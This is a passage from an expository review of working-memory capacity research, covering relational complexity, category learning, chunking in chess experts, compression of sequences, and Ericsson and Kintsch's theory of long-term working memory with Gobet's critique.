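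Proportion is a good test case because Halford and colleagues used it as an example of a relation with four variables. To check whether 4/8 = 12/24, a person can divide 4 by 8 to get 0.5, divide 12 by 24 to get 0.5, and compare the results. No step involves more than three numbers. Halford and colleagues accept this, but reply that planning the procedure, or understanding why it works, requires the person to represent all four terms. The claim about planning is the weaker one, since most people who can do the calculation learnt it from a teacher and never had to plan it. The claim about understanding is also open to doubt. A pupil might first learn what a ratio is, practise until "ratio" is a chunk, and then understand a proportion as two equal ratios. It would be hard to say when that pupil had to consider all four terms together.

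Pascual-Leone, by contrast, argued that the two ratios should count as well as the four terms, which makes six variables. His own theory implies that people can handle seven from about the age of 15. Halford and colleagues answer that the ratios count only if the person computes them, and that he offered no evidence for a capacity of seven. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments to find out why Cowan's model gives four units and Pascual-Leone's gives seven. Viewing time, one possible explanation, did not account for the difference in one of the tasks, where people had the same average capacity with long and brief viewing.

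Two problems with the same logical structure can also differ greatly in difficulty. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller surprisingly hard. If Sunday is day 1 and x is tomorrow, the same problem is x − 1 − 2 + 5 = 6, or x + 2 = 6, so x is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday. Sweller argued that problems with the same structure must have the same relational complexity, in which case relational complexity cannot explain why one is harder. Halford and colleagues reply that relational complexity depends on the mental process used to solve a problem. People already know how to solve the equation in small steps, but to find the steps in the word problem they must first work out how all its parts fit together.

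This answer is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a task turns out to be easier than its number of variables suggests, Halford can say that people chunked the variables or split the task into steps. Pascual-Leone called these "theoretical loopholes". Halford and colleagues reply that researchers must establish how people do a task before predicting its difficulty, and that they can check objectively whether a relation can be taken apart, as in the sports example. They also say that they used the method to predict the difficulty of several tasks before anyone had observed it, including one in which children judge whether a balance will tip. Such advance predictions are the right answer to the charge. But the check with lists shows only whether a relation is *logically* divisible, and a person may have a shortcut that the experimenter has not thought of.

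The wording may also have affected the results of the bar-graph experiment. A four-way description contains a comparison of comparisons of comparisons, which is awkward English whatever the reader's capacity. Matching the amount of text does not fix this, because two short sentences can be easier to read than one long one. People's state of mind when they start the task may matter as well. In one experiment in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, 86 students did similar problems about cakes after either making up analogies between very different things or only evaluating them. The paper concludes that making up analogies helps people relate variables. If a short exercise can do that, scores on the task do not measure only a fixed capacity.

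*Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* points out that having to remember information for a later step can also overload people, even if that information has nothing to do with the current step. When adding 79 and 86 mentally, for example, a person has to remember the 5 from the units column while adding the tens. Halford and colleagues made the same distinction between storage and processing at the outset, so this point limits the scope of their measure but doesn't contradict it.

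### What children can relate

Most two-year-olds can relate two variables, most five-year-olds can relate three, and young adults can relate four, according to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*. One test of relating three variables is transitive inference. A child who learns that Tom is taller than John, and that John is taller than Stan, has to combine the two facts to conclude that Tom is taller than Stan. John could be in the middle or at the bottom given only the first fact, and in the middle or at the top given only the second, so the child needs both facts to place him in the middle.

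Andrews and Halford tested this with coloured blocks. Children saw pairs that showed A above B, B above C, C above D and D above E. They had to work out the order of B and D, then place C. A child who had combined the pairs into one ordered series would know that C went in between. Among children who placed B and D correctly, 42% of four-year-olds and 95% of six-year-olds also placed C correctly. Halford and colleagues report in their reply that children did much better when they could build the series one block at a time as the pairs appeared, which meant they had to consider only one relation at each step.

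Another test is class inclusion. A child who sees five apples and three pears has to say whether there are more apples or more pieces of fruit. Young children often answer "apples", apparently because they compare the apples with the pears. To answer correctly, a child has to relate three classes: the fruit, the apples and the other fruit. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* observes that children start to succeed at both tasks around the age of five. It treats the exact age as less informative than whether the same children pass or fail both, because the tasks seem to share little except their structure.

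This is reasonable evidence that the number of related variables matters in development, but weaker evidence that growing capacity causes the improvement. Between four and six, children also learn words, gain experience with sorting and ordering, and get better at understanding what adults are asking. A five-year-old who fails to compare apples with fruit may have misunderstood a strange question. The experiment with blocks is more convincing because children who could not combine the relations mentally did better when they could deal with them one at a time.

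### Learning new categories

A new category can also require people to consider several features together. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied how people learn to divide eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three features, such as size, colour and shape, and learners found out by trial and error which group each belonged to. People learn quickly if one group contains all the black objects. They take longer if it contains the black circles and white squares, because neither colour nor shape alone shows which group an object belongs to. The hardest group to learn contains the objects that have exactly one or all three of the properties large, black and round. Changing any one feature of an object moves it into the other group, so learners have to consider all three features every time.

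In 2000, Jacob Feldman proposed that, in general, a category is harder to learn the less its description can be compressed. He looked for the shortest logical formula, made from "and", "or" and "not", that picks out the right objects, and measured its length by counting how many times features appear in it. "Black" has a length of one, "black and round, or white and square" has four, and the category based on odd numbers has ten. Across a much larger set of categories than the original six, he found that difficulty rose in proportion to this length.

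Neither the length of a category's formula nor the number of variables in it fully explains how hard people find the category. "Small and black, or large and round" has a formula of length four, the same as "black and round, or white and square", but it involves three variables instead of two. People in the original experiment found it harder, which the extra variable can explain but the length can't. The category based on odd numbers was much harder still because its formula is longer, although it also involves three variables. (Feldman's first calculations gave some categories a longer formula than they needed, which partly hid the problem.) Work published by Kurtz and colleagues in 2013 suggests that the advantage of the two-variable category depends partly on whether the instructions encourage people to look for a rule.

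The length of a formula also depends on the language used to write it. In a logic with a symbol for "one or the other but not both", the shortest formula for the category based on odd numbers mentions each feature only once. People can also describe the category briefly with the phrase "an odd number". This description is hard to discover, but people who think of it can classify an object by counting its properties, without ever considering all three features together.

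If working memory limits which categories people can learn, people with a larger capacity should have the greatest advantage on the most complex ones. In 2011, Lewandowsky tested 113 people on several measures of working memory and all six of the original category problems. A larger capacity strongly predicted better learning, but a single underlying ability accounted for performance on all six problems, from the easiest to the hardest. This looks more like a general advantage in learning than a limit that affects only complex categories.

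A larger working memory is not always an advantage. In 2008, DeCaro, Thomas and Beilock asked people to learn categories that depended on a combination of features too complicated to state as a simple rule. People with a smaller working memory took fewer trials to get eight answers right in a row. The researchers suggested that people with a larger capacity wasted time testing elaborate rules, while the others learned the categories by association. Tharp and Pickering objected in 2009 that a person can get eight in a row with a simple rule that works most of the time. The people with a smaller capacity may have found such a rule sooner, without learning the categories as intended. The result still shows that a complicated category does not have to place heavy demands on working memory if the learner has an easier way to get most of the answers.

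### Other animals

Animals sometimes appear to reason about relations when they are doing something simpler. Researchers have trained pigeons, humans and other species to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. When B and D then appear together for the first time, the animals tend to choose B, as if they had inferred that B ranks higher. Halford and colleagues point to a model by Wynne that explains the pigeons' choices by how strongly they have learnt to prefer each item, without representing the order. McGonigle and Jones found that picking out the middle item of a set is harder than making these choices, as expected if it requires relating three items.

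Estimates of chimpanzees' working memory disagree. Kawai and Matsuzawa concluded that one chimpanzee, Ai, could remember five numerals. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa showed her son Ayumu five numerals scattered across a screen for about a fifth of a second before squares covered them. He touched the squares in the right numerical order on about 80% of trials, while university students did so on about 40%. But Ayumu had practised far more, and Silberberg and Kearns reported in 2009 that people who practised the task could match him. He may also have relied on a brief sensory image, of the kind Sperling found in people, because the numerals disappeared only moments before he responded.

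Other evidence suggests a smaller capacity. In 2008, the anthropologist Dwight Read estimated that chimpanzees can hold only about two things in mind. He based this partly on nut-cracking, which requires an animal to combine a nut, a stone to hit it with and a surface to put it on. Some wild chimpanzees never learn to do this, but they may fail for other reasons, such as poor coordination or lack of opportunity. An animal also doesn't necessarily have to consider every object in a task at once. A chimpanzee could put the nut on the surface first and then think only about hitting it.

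Tests of relations are closer to what concepts require. Halford and colleagues describe chimpanzees as possibly transitional between humans and other animals, because they can solve simple analogies, such as "small square is to large square as small circle is to large circle". This analogy has four shapes, but an animal could solve it without relating all four at once. It could notice that the first pair goes from small to large, remember only that, and look for a second pair that does the same.

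## How chunking fits large structures into a few items

The limits on how much people can remember and relate at once apply to chunks, and a chunk can hold more as a person learns. In chess, for example, a king that has castled often stands next to a rook, behind a row of three pawns. A beginner sees five separate pieces, which is more than most people can link at once. The beginner might first learn the row of pawns as a unit and later join it to the king and the rook, which leaves only three items to link. Each further encounter strengthens the association in long-term memory, until the player recognizes the whole corner at a glance.

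From then on, working memory only needs to hold something short that stands for the group. Chase and Simon (1973) proposed in *Perception in Chess* that this is a label, which a chess player uses to find the pieces in long-term memory. They estimated that people take about two seconds to recognize a chunk and store its label, and a few tenths of a second to recover each piece.

### Chess positions, real and random

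Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers rearranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master apparently had an ordinary memory but knew a great many patterns.

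To find the chunks, the researchers timed the pauses between pieces. They also had the players copy positions in plain view and noted which pieces the players placed after each glance. Pieces placed after a single glance tended to defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares, or share a colour and type, as did pieces placed from memory within two seconds of each other. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the previous one little more often than expected by chance. A pause of two seconds therefore seems a reasonable sign that a new chunk has begun. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour.

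The master's chunks were larger, as Chase and Simon expected. In the middle-game positions, the first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces for the master, 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. But the master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position compared with 5.7 and 5.3, although they had expected the number to be the same for everyone. They suggested that the master had grouped some chunks into larger ones, or had used knowledge of chess to work out where other pieces must have been. In either case, the pauses show how many groups a player put on the board, which may be more than the player held in mind at once, so these figures are only weak evidence against Cowan's limit of about four.

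The textbook finding that skill doesn't help players remember random positions came from a 1973 experiment with only three players. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments, including that one, in which players saw random positions for three to ten seconds. The strongest group remembered more pieces than the weakest in every experiment except the 1973 one. If skill made no difference, the strongest group would do this well in only about one in 600 such collections. But the advantage was small. An extra 400 Elo rating points, which measure playing strength, went with remembering about one more piece from a random position, compared with about five more from a position in a real game.

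Masters probably recall more from random boards than weaker players do because they know more patterns, and a random board contains a few familiar ones by chance. A computer model that learnt chunks from real games also recalled more from random boards as it acquired more of them. Guessing more is a less likely explanation, because masters in Gobet and Simon's experiments did not put significantly more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. The masters' advantage on random boards therefore supports the chunking theory. It is hard to reconcile with theories that explain masters' memory by their grasp of a position's deeper meaning, because a random position has none.

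### Chunking as compression

People can also shorten a list they have never seen before by noticing a pattern in it. The digits 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 7, 5, 3 are too many for some people to repeat, but they consist of two runs, one rising from 3 by ones and the other falling from 9 by twos. *What's magic about magic numbers?* (Mathy and Feldman, 2012) defines a chunk as a unit in a maximally compressed code, meaning the shortest description from which the whole list can be recovered. Mathy and Feldman gave people sequences that varied in regularity and found that digit span depended on the sequence's compressed length. *Chunk Formation in Immediate Memory and How It Relates to Data Compression* (Chekaf, Cowan and Mathy) found that people could remember about three items when the material had no structure, and that this number rose steadily as the material became more structured.

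Compression may also explain where people divide a list. Gauvrit (2014) suggests that people make each chunk as simple as possible, for example by splitting AAABABABA into AAA and BABABA. A person could then shorten BABABA to "BA three times". Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, tested a code that allows such repetitions inside other repetitions. The length of the shortest description in this code predicted people's memory for sequences of two symbols better than six earlier models did. However, as with Feldman's logical formulas for categories, the shortest description depends on the language it is written in, so a researcher has to choose a language before the theory can make predictions.

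A code can save space even without a visible pattern if some items are more common than others. Suppose one pair of colours appears half the time, a second pair a quarter of the time, and two more pairs an eighth of the time each. A code that uses one bit for the first pair, two for the second and three for each of the others needs 1.75 bits on average, while a code that ignores the frequencies needs two. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Norris, Kalm and Hall, 2019) describes an experiment by Brady and colleagues that tested whether people benefit in this way. Participants saw four circles for one second, each with an inner and an outer colour, and then had to recall one of the eight colours. Some colour pairs appeared more often than others.

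As participants learnt the common pairs, they remembered more colours, but the estimated amount of information they held, in bits, stayed the same. This qualifies Miller's conclusion that memory depends on the number of chunks and hardly at all on how much information each contains. Chunharas and Brady, in *Chunking, Attraction, Repulsion, and Ensemble Effects Are Ubiquitous in Visual Working Memory*, argue that chunking is common even in memory for simple displays. If so, researchers using visual tests of capacity cannot safely assume that each coloured square is a separate item.

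### Does a chunk leave more room for other things?

People might remember familiar groups better without compressing them. They could store every part as usual and use long-term memory to repair any parts that fade, which psychologists call redintegration. Norris and colleagues describe this with Bayes' theorem, which weighs the evidence for each possibility by how common it is. Suppose someone hears "lisp", and the faded memory fits "lisp" 1.5 times as well as "list". If "list" is ten times as common, it is still the better guess, by a factor of 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7. People do tend to recall rare words as common ones that sound similar.

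Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing memory for the rest of the list. Suppose one person has to remember F, B, I, D, Q, B and another I, F, B, D, Q, B. If "FBI" takes up less room than three unrelated letters, the first person should remember the last three letters better. If long-term memory only helps to repair "FBI", both people should remember those letters equally well.

In *How does chunking help working memory*, Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019) trained 20 students on lists of two or four words until they could recall them perfectly. On each trial, the students then had to remember two short lists, either of which could be new or already learnt. They remembered a new list better when the other list was a learnt one. When they recalled the new list first, it made no difference whether the learnt list had two words or four. This is weaker support than it looks for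 the idea that a chunk takes up one place whatever its size, because the words of a learnt list never appeared in any other list. The students could therefore remember just its first word and recover the others later.

The next experiment prevented this by using well-known three-letter acronyms whose letters also appeared elsewhere. Another 20 students saw three rows of letters, one letter per second. When the first row was an acronym, they remembered the later rows better than when all three rows were unfamiliar. An acronym in the last row did not help with the earlier ones, presumably because its letters took up room before the students could recognize it. A single letter in the first row helped more than an acronym did, and a further experiment found the same difference when students repeated "ba bi bu" aloud to hinder rehearsal. Thalmann and colleagues concluded that chunking does free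 up capacity, but that the number of chunks that fit depends on their size. They also suggested that some of the separate letters might linger after a student has recognized the acronym. If so, the extra load may come from forming the chunk rather than holding it.

Norris and colleagues found that small chunks may not save any room in working memory. In each of six experiments, they tested 28 people on lists that mixed single words with familiar groups. In the first, people saw seven words, some in pairs such as "oil can", and then had to pick each word they had seen from two alternatives. They were right about 80% of the time for words from pairs and 73% for single words, however many pairs the list contained. The pairs therefore did not help people remember the single words, as redintegration predicts. More training on the pairs did not change this. When people had to recall the list in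 order, they did remember single words better if the list contained pairs, but perhaps only because the pairs left fewer positions where a single word could have been.

When a list contained enough groups of three words, however, the single words in it were easier to remember. In the recall experiments, this benefit was mainly for words that came after a group. Norris and colleagues think it takes effort to recognize a group, replace it with something shorter and later turn it back into words. In their view, replacing two words saves too little to justify this effort, but replacing three may save enough.

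Other experiments support the idea that recoding takes time. Sidney Smith greatly increased his memory for binary digits by renaming them in groups of three. But when Glanzer and Fleishman trained people for nine days and then showed them nine binary digits for half a second, those who had learnt Smith's code did worse than people using other methods. In another experiment that Norris and colleagues describe, people who had practised a similar code for 28 sessions gained far less from it when the digits came four times as fast.

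The experiments therefore show that chunks can save room, but not that they always do. In all of them, people also had to take in the parts before they could replace them with a chunk. Someone who thinks of multiplication while pricing a floor starts from the chunk and may never bring its parts to mind, in which case there are no parts to recode or to repair as they fade. Familiar concepts therefore probably save more room than the word lists suggest, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

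### Chunks inside chunks

A chunk can have other chunks as its members. If each chunk unpacks into four items, five levels of nesting are enough to reach 4⁵ = 1,024 elements, although a person holds only about four items in mind at any moment. Chase and Simon suspected that the chess master they studied had arranged chunks in this way, and people who train themselves to remember long strings of digits also put groups inside larger groups. In *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory*, Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026) show that nesting can increase the capacity of a model network of neurons, though they fixed many aspects of the mechanism in advance, according to the journal's assessment.

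By Chase and Simon's figures, opening a chunk and recalling its four members takes roughly three seconds. Finding one particular element means opening five chunks, which takes about 15 seconds. To go through all 1,024, a person has to open 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 chunks, which takes about 17 minutes. Real times would vary greatly with practice, but going through every element would still take far longer than finding one.

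Comparing elements is a bigger problem. The 1,024 elements form 523,776 possible pairs, and only 1,536 of these, or one in 341, belong to the same group of four. A person who opens one chunk after another will never see the members of any other pair side by side. They could fetch two elements from distant groups, but they would need a reason to choose those two. Nesting therefore works well when the important relations are inside groups or between whole groups, but badly when they connect individual elements in different groups.

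### What a chunk hides

Halford and colleagues use speed to illustrate what people lose by chunking. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables. A driver who reads 60 km/h from a dial treats it as a single quantity. To work out how speed changes when the distance increases and the time decreases, the driver has to go back to all three variables. For example, a trip of 120 km in two hours has an average speed of 60 km/h. If the distance rises by a tenth and the time falls by a fifth, the average rises to 132 ÷ 1.6 = 82.5 km/h.

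Using a chunk without unpacking it can lead to mistakes. Suppose a driver travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. The trip out takes two hours and the trip back takes one, so the driver covers 120 km in three hours, at an average of 40 km/h. Someone who treats the two speeds as plain numbers may average them and answer 45 km/h, overlooking that the driver spends twice as long at the lower speed.

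Chunking helps because a closed chunk can become part of another relation. Acceleration is the change from one speed to another, divided by the time it takes. Once acceleration is a chunk, people can think of force as mass times acceleration. If a 1,000 kg car goes from 10 to 30 metres per second in five seconds, its acceleration is 4 metres per second squared, and the force on it is 4,000 newtons. This relation has seven variables if each speed is written as a distance and a time, but when it is built in stages, speed involves three, acceleration four and force three. Halford and colleagues argue that people can build more and more advanced concepts this way without ever relating more than four variables at once.

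Two conference abstracts from 2026 suggest that chunks also behave as wholes in simpler memory tasks. Chang and Awh (2026), in *Multi-item arrays are retrieved from long-term memory into working memory*, conclude that people retrieve a learnt display of several items as a single unit. Ertas and Gunseli (2026), in *Buy One, Get the Rest Free*, report that accessing one member of a chunk activates the others, even when this makes the task harder. Accessing part of a chunk may therefore bring more to mind than the person needs.

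### Which structures can people chunk?

A structure is easy to chunk if its parts fall into groups that interact only weakly with one another. Herbert Simon described such systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) and called them nearly decomposable. His example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room soon reach about the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. A person needs only one temperature per room to predict the slow changes.

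Suppose four rooms each contain four cubicles. The 16 cubicles form 120 pairs, of which 24 share a room. The cubicles in each of the other 96 pairs affect each other only weakly, so a person can replace those 96 relations with six relations between rooms and lose little accuracy. Halford's test with the lists of sports and places was stricter, because it allowed no loss of information. Simon's looser condition is closer to how people use concepts, since an approximate answer is often good enough.

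Chess positions partly meet this condition. Pieces that defend each other often stand close together, but a rook can threaten a king from the other side of the board. Chase and Simon picked out the 18 strongest attacks in their positions, and in 11 of them the master had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk. The pieces under attack rarely belonged to that chunk, so the master had to relate one chunk to another to see the threat.

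Simon also suspected that people may overlook or fail to understand complex systems that lack this kind of structure. If he was right, the success of chunking is less impressive than it looks, because people mostly study the systems it suits. But a system whose parts all matter together can also be easy to handle.

The parity of ten yes-or-no answers is whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Changing any one answer changes the parity, so nobody can work it out without all ten. Yet a person can go through the answers in order and remember only whether the count of yeses so far is odd or even, because each yes reverses this and each no leaves it unchanged. This requires remembering only one bit at a time, however many questions there are.

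Parity would count as impossible to split under Halford's test, because the test uses only the original variables. It can be split by adding a new variable that records whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even. Unlike a chunk, this variable can't be unpacked into its parts, since "odd" after five answers could stand for any of 16 combinations. It is also hard to discover, as with the category based on odd numbers, which is parity with three features.

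The order of the steps can also affect how much a person has to remember. Suppose someone is checking whether the last five of ten answers repeat the first five. A person who takes the answers in order has to remember five of them before making any comparison. If the answers are on paper, the person can compare the first with the sixth, the second with the seventh and so on, and needs to remember only whether every pair has matched so far.

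Most functions of ten yes-or-no answers have no such shortcut. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a function assigns a yes or a no to each, so its full table contains 1,024 bits and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions. There are far fewer short descriptions than functions, so in any given language, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table, and fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter.

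With the table on paper, a person can still find the result for any combination while keeping only a few things in mind, because each answer rules out half the remaining rows until one is left. They could even learn a name for the function and use it as a single item, as long as the table stayed on paper or in long-term memory. But for nearly all such functions, no way of grouping the rows would let them replace the table with anything much smaller, because no much shorter description exists.

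## How experts use long-term memory as working memory

Most strings of random digits, like most functions of ten yes-or-no answers, cannot be compressed much. Yet a college student known as S.F. learnt to repeat 79 random digits in order after hearing them once. He began with an ordinary span of about seven and practised for more than 230 hours (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, 1980). *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) describes his method.

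### S.F. and the running times

An experimenter read digits to S.F. at one per second. If he repeated a list correctly, the next one was a digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was a digit shorter. For four days he did about as well as another student who never improved much, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped. S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. For example, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He later added ages and dates for groups that could not be times, so he remembered 896 as the age of a very old man, 89.6, and 1943 as near the end of the Second World War.

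The researchers tested whether these codes mattered by giving him lists with no running times. His span fell from about 16 digits to 13. A few days later, lists of only running times raised his span from about 15 to nearly 20.

The codes alone cannot explain a span of 80. Someone who can hold three or four groups of up to four digits each should recall about 16 digits. S.F. did struggle at about that point, because he could not keep more than three or four running times in order. He got past this by putting groups inside larger groups, such as two groups of four digits followed by two groups of three. When the larger groups became too big, he added another level. By the end, he divided a list of 80 digits into 22 groups and knew before the list began where each would go.

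A plan like this is a retrieval structure, which is a learned, stable set of cues that lets an expert store new information in long-term memory and get it back quickly. Orators in ancient Greece and Rome used another kind, now called the method of loci. They imagined each item on a list in a different part of a familiar building and recalled the items by walking through the building in their minds. S.F.'s cues were positions in his hierarchy instead of places in a building.

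Another student practised the same task for about 100 hours and invented codes as good as S.F.'s, based on dates and times of day. She remembered 9365342 as 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. But she grouped the digits in whatever way occurred to her, and she stopped improving at about 18 digits. A second runner, whom the researchers taught to use S.F.'s whole method, was slightly ahead of him after 75 hours. A comparison of three people, one of whom lost interest and quit, is not strong evidence by itself. Still, her limit was roughly what we would expect if she could remember the order of only about four groups.

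By the time S.F. started to recall a list, nearly all of it was in long-term memory. Reciting the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recall made him forget little except the last group, which he had been rehearsing. After two years of practice, he could also recall more than 90% of all the digits he had heard in an hour's session. But he needed working memory to get the digits into long-term memory. When he had to repeat a spoken letter after each group, his span fell by 35%. At any moment he seemed to be holding the last one to three digits, the group before them, and the knowledge he was using to code that group.

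His working memory had apparently not grown. After three months of practice he could repeat only about six consonants, because he had no running times for letters. He never coded more than five digits as one unit, and after failed attempts with five groups he never clustered more than four groups together. A memory skill can spread to new material if the person learns to translate that material into a familiar form. Delaney (2018), in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, describes a memory expert called Rajan who learnt to turn ten symbols, such as @ and #, into digits, and could repeat 26 symbols after eight practice sessions.

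S.F. could recall some information about a memorized list much faster than other information. In tests with 30-digit lists, Chase and Ericsson showed him a group of digits, and he pointed to its position in 1.2 seconds on average. When they gave him all but the last digit of a group, he supplied it in 1.8 seconds. Given a position, he took almost seven seconds to name the group. Naming the group just before or after a given one took him 4.4 seconds if both were in the same larger group, and 10.1 seconds if they were not.

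*Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV* (Richman, Staszewski and Simon, 1995) reports that a later subject, D.D., used the same kinds of code and reached 104 digits after about 865 sessions. Nobody needs to repeat 104 random digits in practice, so it matters more whether people use anything similar in ordinary skilled work.

### Ericsson and Kintsch's theory

Ericsson and Kintsch argued in 1995 that experts can use long-term memory almost as readily as working memory, within their area of skill. They called long-term memory used this way "long-term working memory", but did not propose a new store in the brain. Hambrick (1998), summarizing the theory, describes it as a set of acquired methods for storing information in long-term memory so that it stays accessible.

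One expert they discuss is J.C., a waiter who could remember many dinner orders without writing them down. When a customer ordered a main course, J.C. recognized what kind of item it was and linked it to the other main courses that people at the table had ordered. According to the theory, his working memory then had to hold only a cue, such as "main courses", and thinking of the cue brought back the orders associated with it. One kind of link connects an item to a place in a retrieval structure, like S.F.'s positions, and the other connects it to things the expert already knows and to other items in the same task.

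This works only if the expert knows the subject well, has practised storing this kind of information, and can predict which parts they will need later. The cues also have to pick out current information rather than old information, because experts reuse the same structure. One solution is to retrieve whatever was last attached to the cue. This suits people who calculate on an imagined abacus, since they replace each intermediate result with the next. As the theory predicts, they remember few of these results afterwards. Waiters and digit experts form extra links between items, and they remember a lot afterwards.

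Ericsson and Kintsch hold that retrieval is fast and reliable, but their theory does not specify how long it takes. Measured times vary widely. S.F. took from about one second to ten to find a group, although after two years he could store one in less than a second. Readers who are interrupted after each sentence of a familiar text take about 0.4 seconds longer per sentence. If the text is difficult and the interruption comes mid-sentence, the delay is 1.3 to 1.8 seconds. Access "almost as ready" as working memory therefore seems to require familiar material as well as practice.

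Ericsson and Kintsch replace the old limit on working memory with limits on how quickly an expert can store information and how efficiently they can retrieve it. They accept that a person also needs enough ordinary working memory to hold the cues and whatever they are storing at the moment.

### Evidence from reading, chess and medicine

Nearly every adult is an expert reader, which makes reading the theory's most important case. Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, in *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, treat understanding a text as expert performance. To follow a page, a reader has to connect it to earlier pages, which contain more than working memory can hold. If readers relied on working memory to make the connection, they should be lost after an interruption that filled it with something else. Murray Glanzer and his colleagues interrupted people with arithmetic or unrelated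 text while they read. The readers slowed down when they resumed, but answered questions about the text as well as people who had read without interruption. Ericsson and Kintsch concluded that a break of more than 30 seconds does no observable harm to comprehension.

Charness found in 1976 that doing another task between seeing a chess position and recalling it had only a small effect on recall. This counts against Chase and Simon's original proposal that masters hold the labels of a few chunks in working memory, because the other task should have pushed the labels out. In medicine, Patel and colleagues gave doctors the facts of a case in random order, and the doctors recalled them grouped into meaningful categories. This shows that the doctors used their knowledge to organize the facts, but not necessarily that they could retrieve them quickly while reasoning.

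Readers could answer questions in Glanzer's experiments from a single line of text, such as one that asked for an ingredient of the poisonous compounds on Jupiter. Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015), in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, used passages from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Readers had to connect information from several paragraphs to answer questions about such things as the author's attitude and what the text implied. In the first experiment, 24 students read four passages, two of them with 15 seconds of arithmetic between paragraphs. On average, they answered 10.8 of 16 questions correctly for the uninterrupted passages and 9.0 of 16 for the interrupted ones. No student did better with interruptions.

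In a second experiment, interruptions lowered scores on comprehension questions from 5.4 out of 8 to 4.4, while scores on questions about single facts stayed at 6.5. In a third, showing a blank screen for 15 seconds before each interruption removed the harm to comprehension. Readers may have used the pause to finish connecting the paragraph to the rest of the text. Foroughi and colleagues also suggest that readers may instead have stored a reminder of where they were, which helped them resume.

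Delaney and Ericsson (2016), in *Long-Term Working Memory and Transient Storage in Reading Comprehension*, offered an explanation of these results within the theory. Two years later, Delaney added that some loss is to be expected, since even Charness had found small effects of long and demanding interruptions, and that it is surprising how much survives. He is right about the facts in a text, which people remembered almost completely. But Ericsson and Kintsch had made a stronger claim about comprehension, and the experiments contradict it. The theory could accommodate these results by allowing that connecting ideas takes more time in working memory than storing them does. Storing facts also takes some time, since Oulasvirta and Saariluoma found in 2006 that interruptions impaired memory for facts when people had to read very fast.

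### Gobet's objections

Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, accepts that experts store information in long-term memory faster than older theories allowed, but he objects to Ericsson and Kintsch's explanation. In his view, they use "retrieval structure" for three different things, so evidence that one exists is not evidence for the others. The first is a deliberate, general-purpose scheme like S.F.'s, which takes months to build and works for any digits. The second is the representation that a reader builds of a particular text, which forms in seconds and becomes harder to use as the text goes on. The third is general knowledge of a subject, which they count as a retrieval structure when they discuss reading.

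Chess is the main test, because Ericsson and Kintsch had offered it as some of their best evidence. They suggested that masters use a mental board of 64 squares as a retrieval structure and can attach a piece to any square. If so, masters should be able to store random positions too, given time. When Saariluoma dictated random positions at two seconds per piece, masters recalled no more than about 60% of the pieces. When he dictated four positions in a row, they recalled about 60% of each position from a real game but only about 10% of each random position. He also dictated sequences of 30 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and asked where the pieces had ended up. Masters located more than 90% of the pieces if the moves were legal, even if otherwise random. If some moves broke the rules, they located about 20%, hardly more than weak players.

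A general-purpose mental board should have handled all these moves equally well. Saariluoma's explanation was that legal moves break up familiar patterns more slowly than illegal ones do. The result suggests that most of what masters store quickly is familiar chunks. It does not show that they fail to use long-term memory, because remembering 60% of a random board still means remembering about 15 pieces.

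The medical evidence is also mixed. In several studies, people partway through their medical training remembered more about a case than experienced doctors. The doctors may have reached a diagnosis sooner and ignored the remaining details. They were also usually older, which could have affected their memory. In another study, hearing symptoms in a scrambled order did impair doctors' recall if the order was relevant to the diagnosis.

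Gobet's last complaint is that the theory is too vague to test. It relies heavily on "patterns" and "schemas" but does not define them, and it does not specify how long storage or retrieval takes. A defender can therefore explain good recall by the retrieval structure and poor recall by the absence of a pattern.

### Templates and the recall of several boards

Gobet and Simon had already proposed an alternative in 1996. In their theory, a chunk that a player meets often enough grows into a template, which has a fixed core of perhaps a dozen pieces and some open slots. A slot might stand for an important square that holds a knight in one game and a bishop in another. Once the player recognizes the type of position, they can fill the slots quickly. In the related computer model of D.D.'s memory, attaching information to a slot takes about a fifth of a second, while Richman and colleagues estimate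 that learning a new chunk takes five seconds or more.

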